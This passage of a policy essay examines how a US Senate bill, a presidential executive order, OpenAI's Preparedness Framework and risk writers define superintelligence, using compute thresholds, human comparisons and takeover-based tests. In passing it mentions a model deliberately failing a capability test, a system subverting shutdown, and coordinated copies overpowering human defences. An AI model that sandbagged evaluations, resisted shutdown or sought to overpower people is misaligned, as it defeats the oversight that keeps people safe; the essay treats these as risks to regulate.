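| May be able to modify or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control | Behaviour and its consequences | How likely this must be, and under what oversight |

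This bill's human comparison requires only that the machine match people across most domains, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. An AI no better than an ordinary professional at anything could therefore count as a superintelligence. The definition is too weak for that term by the consistency test of Goldfeder and colleagues.

The other two parts do more to identify a danger, but they are also vague. Some AI agents already complete tasks that take a person a working week, which one evaluator may consider a long period while another thinks of years. The third part contains both "potentially" and "plausibly", so an evaluator could decide that a system meets it without seeing the system escape control or even improve itself.

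This vagueness would have had little practical effect, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence or require a licence for it. It requires the Department of Energy to study whether AI systems might become superintelligent, and to propose responses that could go as far as nationalisation. Developers who stay out of the department's testing programme face fines of at least $1 million a day, and the bill uses training computation to decide who must take part. If Congress used the same definition in a ban, a developer could face those fines without being able to tell whether its system was legal. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as not enacted in February 2026.

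The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" entirely by behaviour. Some of its examples are alarming, such as a system that subverts attempts to shut it down, but another covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That would include a chatbot that replies in French when its operator has told it to use English. A criterion based on behaviour therefore needs a minimum level of harm to exclude trivial cases, much as a comparison with people needs a margin.

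### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

A year after the senators introduced their bill, President Trump gave the word another meaning. His executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said in a fact sheet that the new name conveys the true capabilities of today's technology, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

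The order's definition of Super Intelligence sets no minimum level of ability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that it covers whatever an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The definition therefore covers a spam filter, because it predicts which messages are junk.

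The order doesn't rename anything in existing statutes, regulations or contracts. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers, and warns that federal language may now diverge from state laws and international standards. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The proposal must consider whether the new term should replace the legal definition of AI.

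If a state required a licence for "any superintelligence" without defining the word, a court could choose Bostrom's meaning, the Senate bill's or the federal government's. Bostrom's might apply to nobody, and the federal government's to most software companies. A law therefore has to state its own test and say that the test overrides the word's ordinary meaning. A neutral term such as "covered system" would be safer still, because it has no established meaning.

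The order also weakens Toner's suggestion that "superintelligence" was still a helpful word for AI far beyond today's. Toner thought existing systems were not yet close enough to blur the word's meaning, but the US government now officially uses almost the same word for them.

### Training computation as a proxy

The U.S. Senate bill's testing duty applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate of the number needed to train a language model is

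C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, that the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces, or tokens, in its training data. A model that uses one trillion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it over the line.

Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The bill's duties cover anyone who takes steps to start a training run of the required size, before there is a model whose ability could be tested. A model might also deliberately fail such a test. Computation on this scale is also hard to hide, because 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

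But computation measures what went into a system, and the ability that a given amount of it produces keeps changing. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, far below the line, and be just as capable. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token. If the model above used 100 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the duty would not apply to it, though it might perform nearly as well.

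The number also doesn't account for what happens after training. For example, a change of harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without extra training. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, and the bill doesn't specify whether the large model's computation counts towards the small model's total. The number would also wrongly bring an enormous model that only predicts the weather into the programme.

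Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution to approve it. This prevents an official from widening the law alone, but it also slows the response when training methods change. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold.

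### A company's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021.

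This is an unusual comparison with people because it measures how much better they do with the model than without it. The fixed date serves the same purpose as the 2010 technology in Genewein and colleagues' definition. The level doesn't depend on general intelligence, so a specialised biology model with few other abilities could exceed it, while a model that proves famous theorems but gives novices no useful help with biology stays below it.

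A tester could measure the help with a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Suppose 60 novices attempt it, and 18 of the 30 with the model succeed, compared with 9 of the 30 without it. The success rate is 30 percentage points higher with the model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 54. The threshold contains no number for "meaningful", so one reviewer might decide that this result meets it, while another might want a larger study. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for the High level as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

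The framework's highest level for self-improvement, "Critical", comes closer to superintelligence. A model can reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. The first criterion again doesn't specify which scientists the model must surpass or by what margin. The second is much easier to check from the company's records, but it is met only after the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch has been under way for months.

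The main weakness of OpenAI's framework as a public standard is that the company runs the tests and can change the rules. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A government could keep the wording of the thresholds but have someone else decide whether a system has reached them.

### Thresholds set by consequences

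Many people worry about superintelligence because a machine might defeat any human attempt to stop it. Some writers on AI risk call such a machine an "overwhelming superintelligence", to distinguish it from one that is merely more capable than any individual. They think people may be able to build and control the weaker kind, but could not control a system able to outplan all of humanity. A threshold can be defined directly by whether a system could overpower human resistance.

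Such a threshold leaves out abilities irrelevant to the danger, such as cooking. It also includes systems that could take power with a narrow set of abilities. Conquerors and dictators have rarely been the most intelligent people of their time, and a machine might likewise gain power through persuasion, speed or numbers. Some critics therefore prefer the term "takeover-capable AI", which does not refer to intelligence.

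Their objection to the word "superintelligence" here is that being overwhelming isn't a property of the machine alone. On an imaginary common scale, let C be what the system can bring to a conflict, D what humanity could bring, and f the share of D that people actually use. The system wins if

C > f × D

Suppose C is 30 and D is 100. If people react slowly and use only a fifth of what they have, they bring 20 against the machine's 30 and lose, but they would beat the same machine if they used half and brought 50. The number of copies also matters. Fifteen coordinated copies that each bring 2 are as dangerous as one system that brings 30, but someone testing a single copy would find nothing alarming.

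Supporters of the idea reply that this dependence is realistic, because stronger defences do reduce the danger. Such dependence suits a threat assessment but is awkward in a law, because a developer could break the law without changing its product if, for example, a bank stopped updating its computers.

A legislature could fix this by writing the defence into the threshold. The law might specify an attack on an isolated copy of a hospital network, defended by 20 professionals using the best tools on sale on 1 January of that year. An agency would update the details every January, so developers would know the standard in advance. If a system broke through in 10 of 50 such exercises, its true success rate would probably lie between 11% and 33%. That would be useful evidence about attacks on hospitals, but not enough to tell whether the system could take over a country.

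The law should also distinguish systems that could overpower people from systems that could build another system that would. People may still be able to control the second kind by monitoring it and limiting its access to chips, money and laboratories, but those measures may be too late for the first kind. A warning threshold therefore has to be well below the level it warns about. For example, it could be set at success against a much weaker defence than the real one. Cotra similarly argues against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions.
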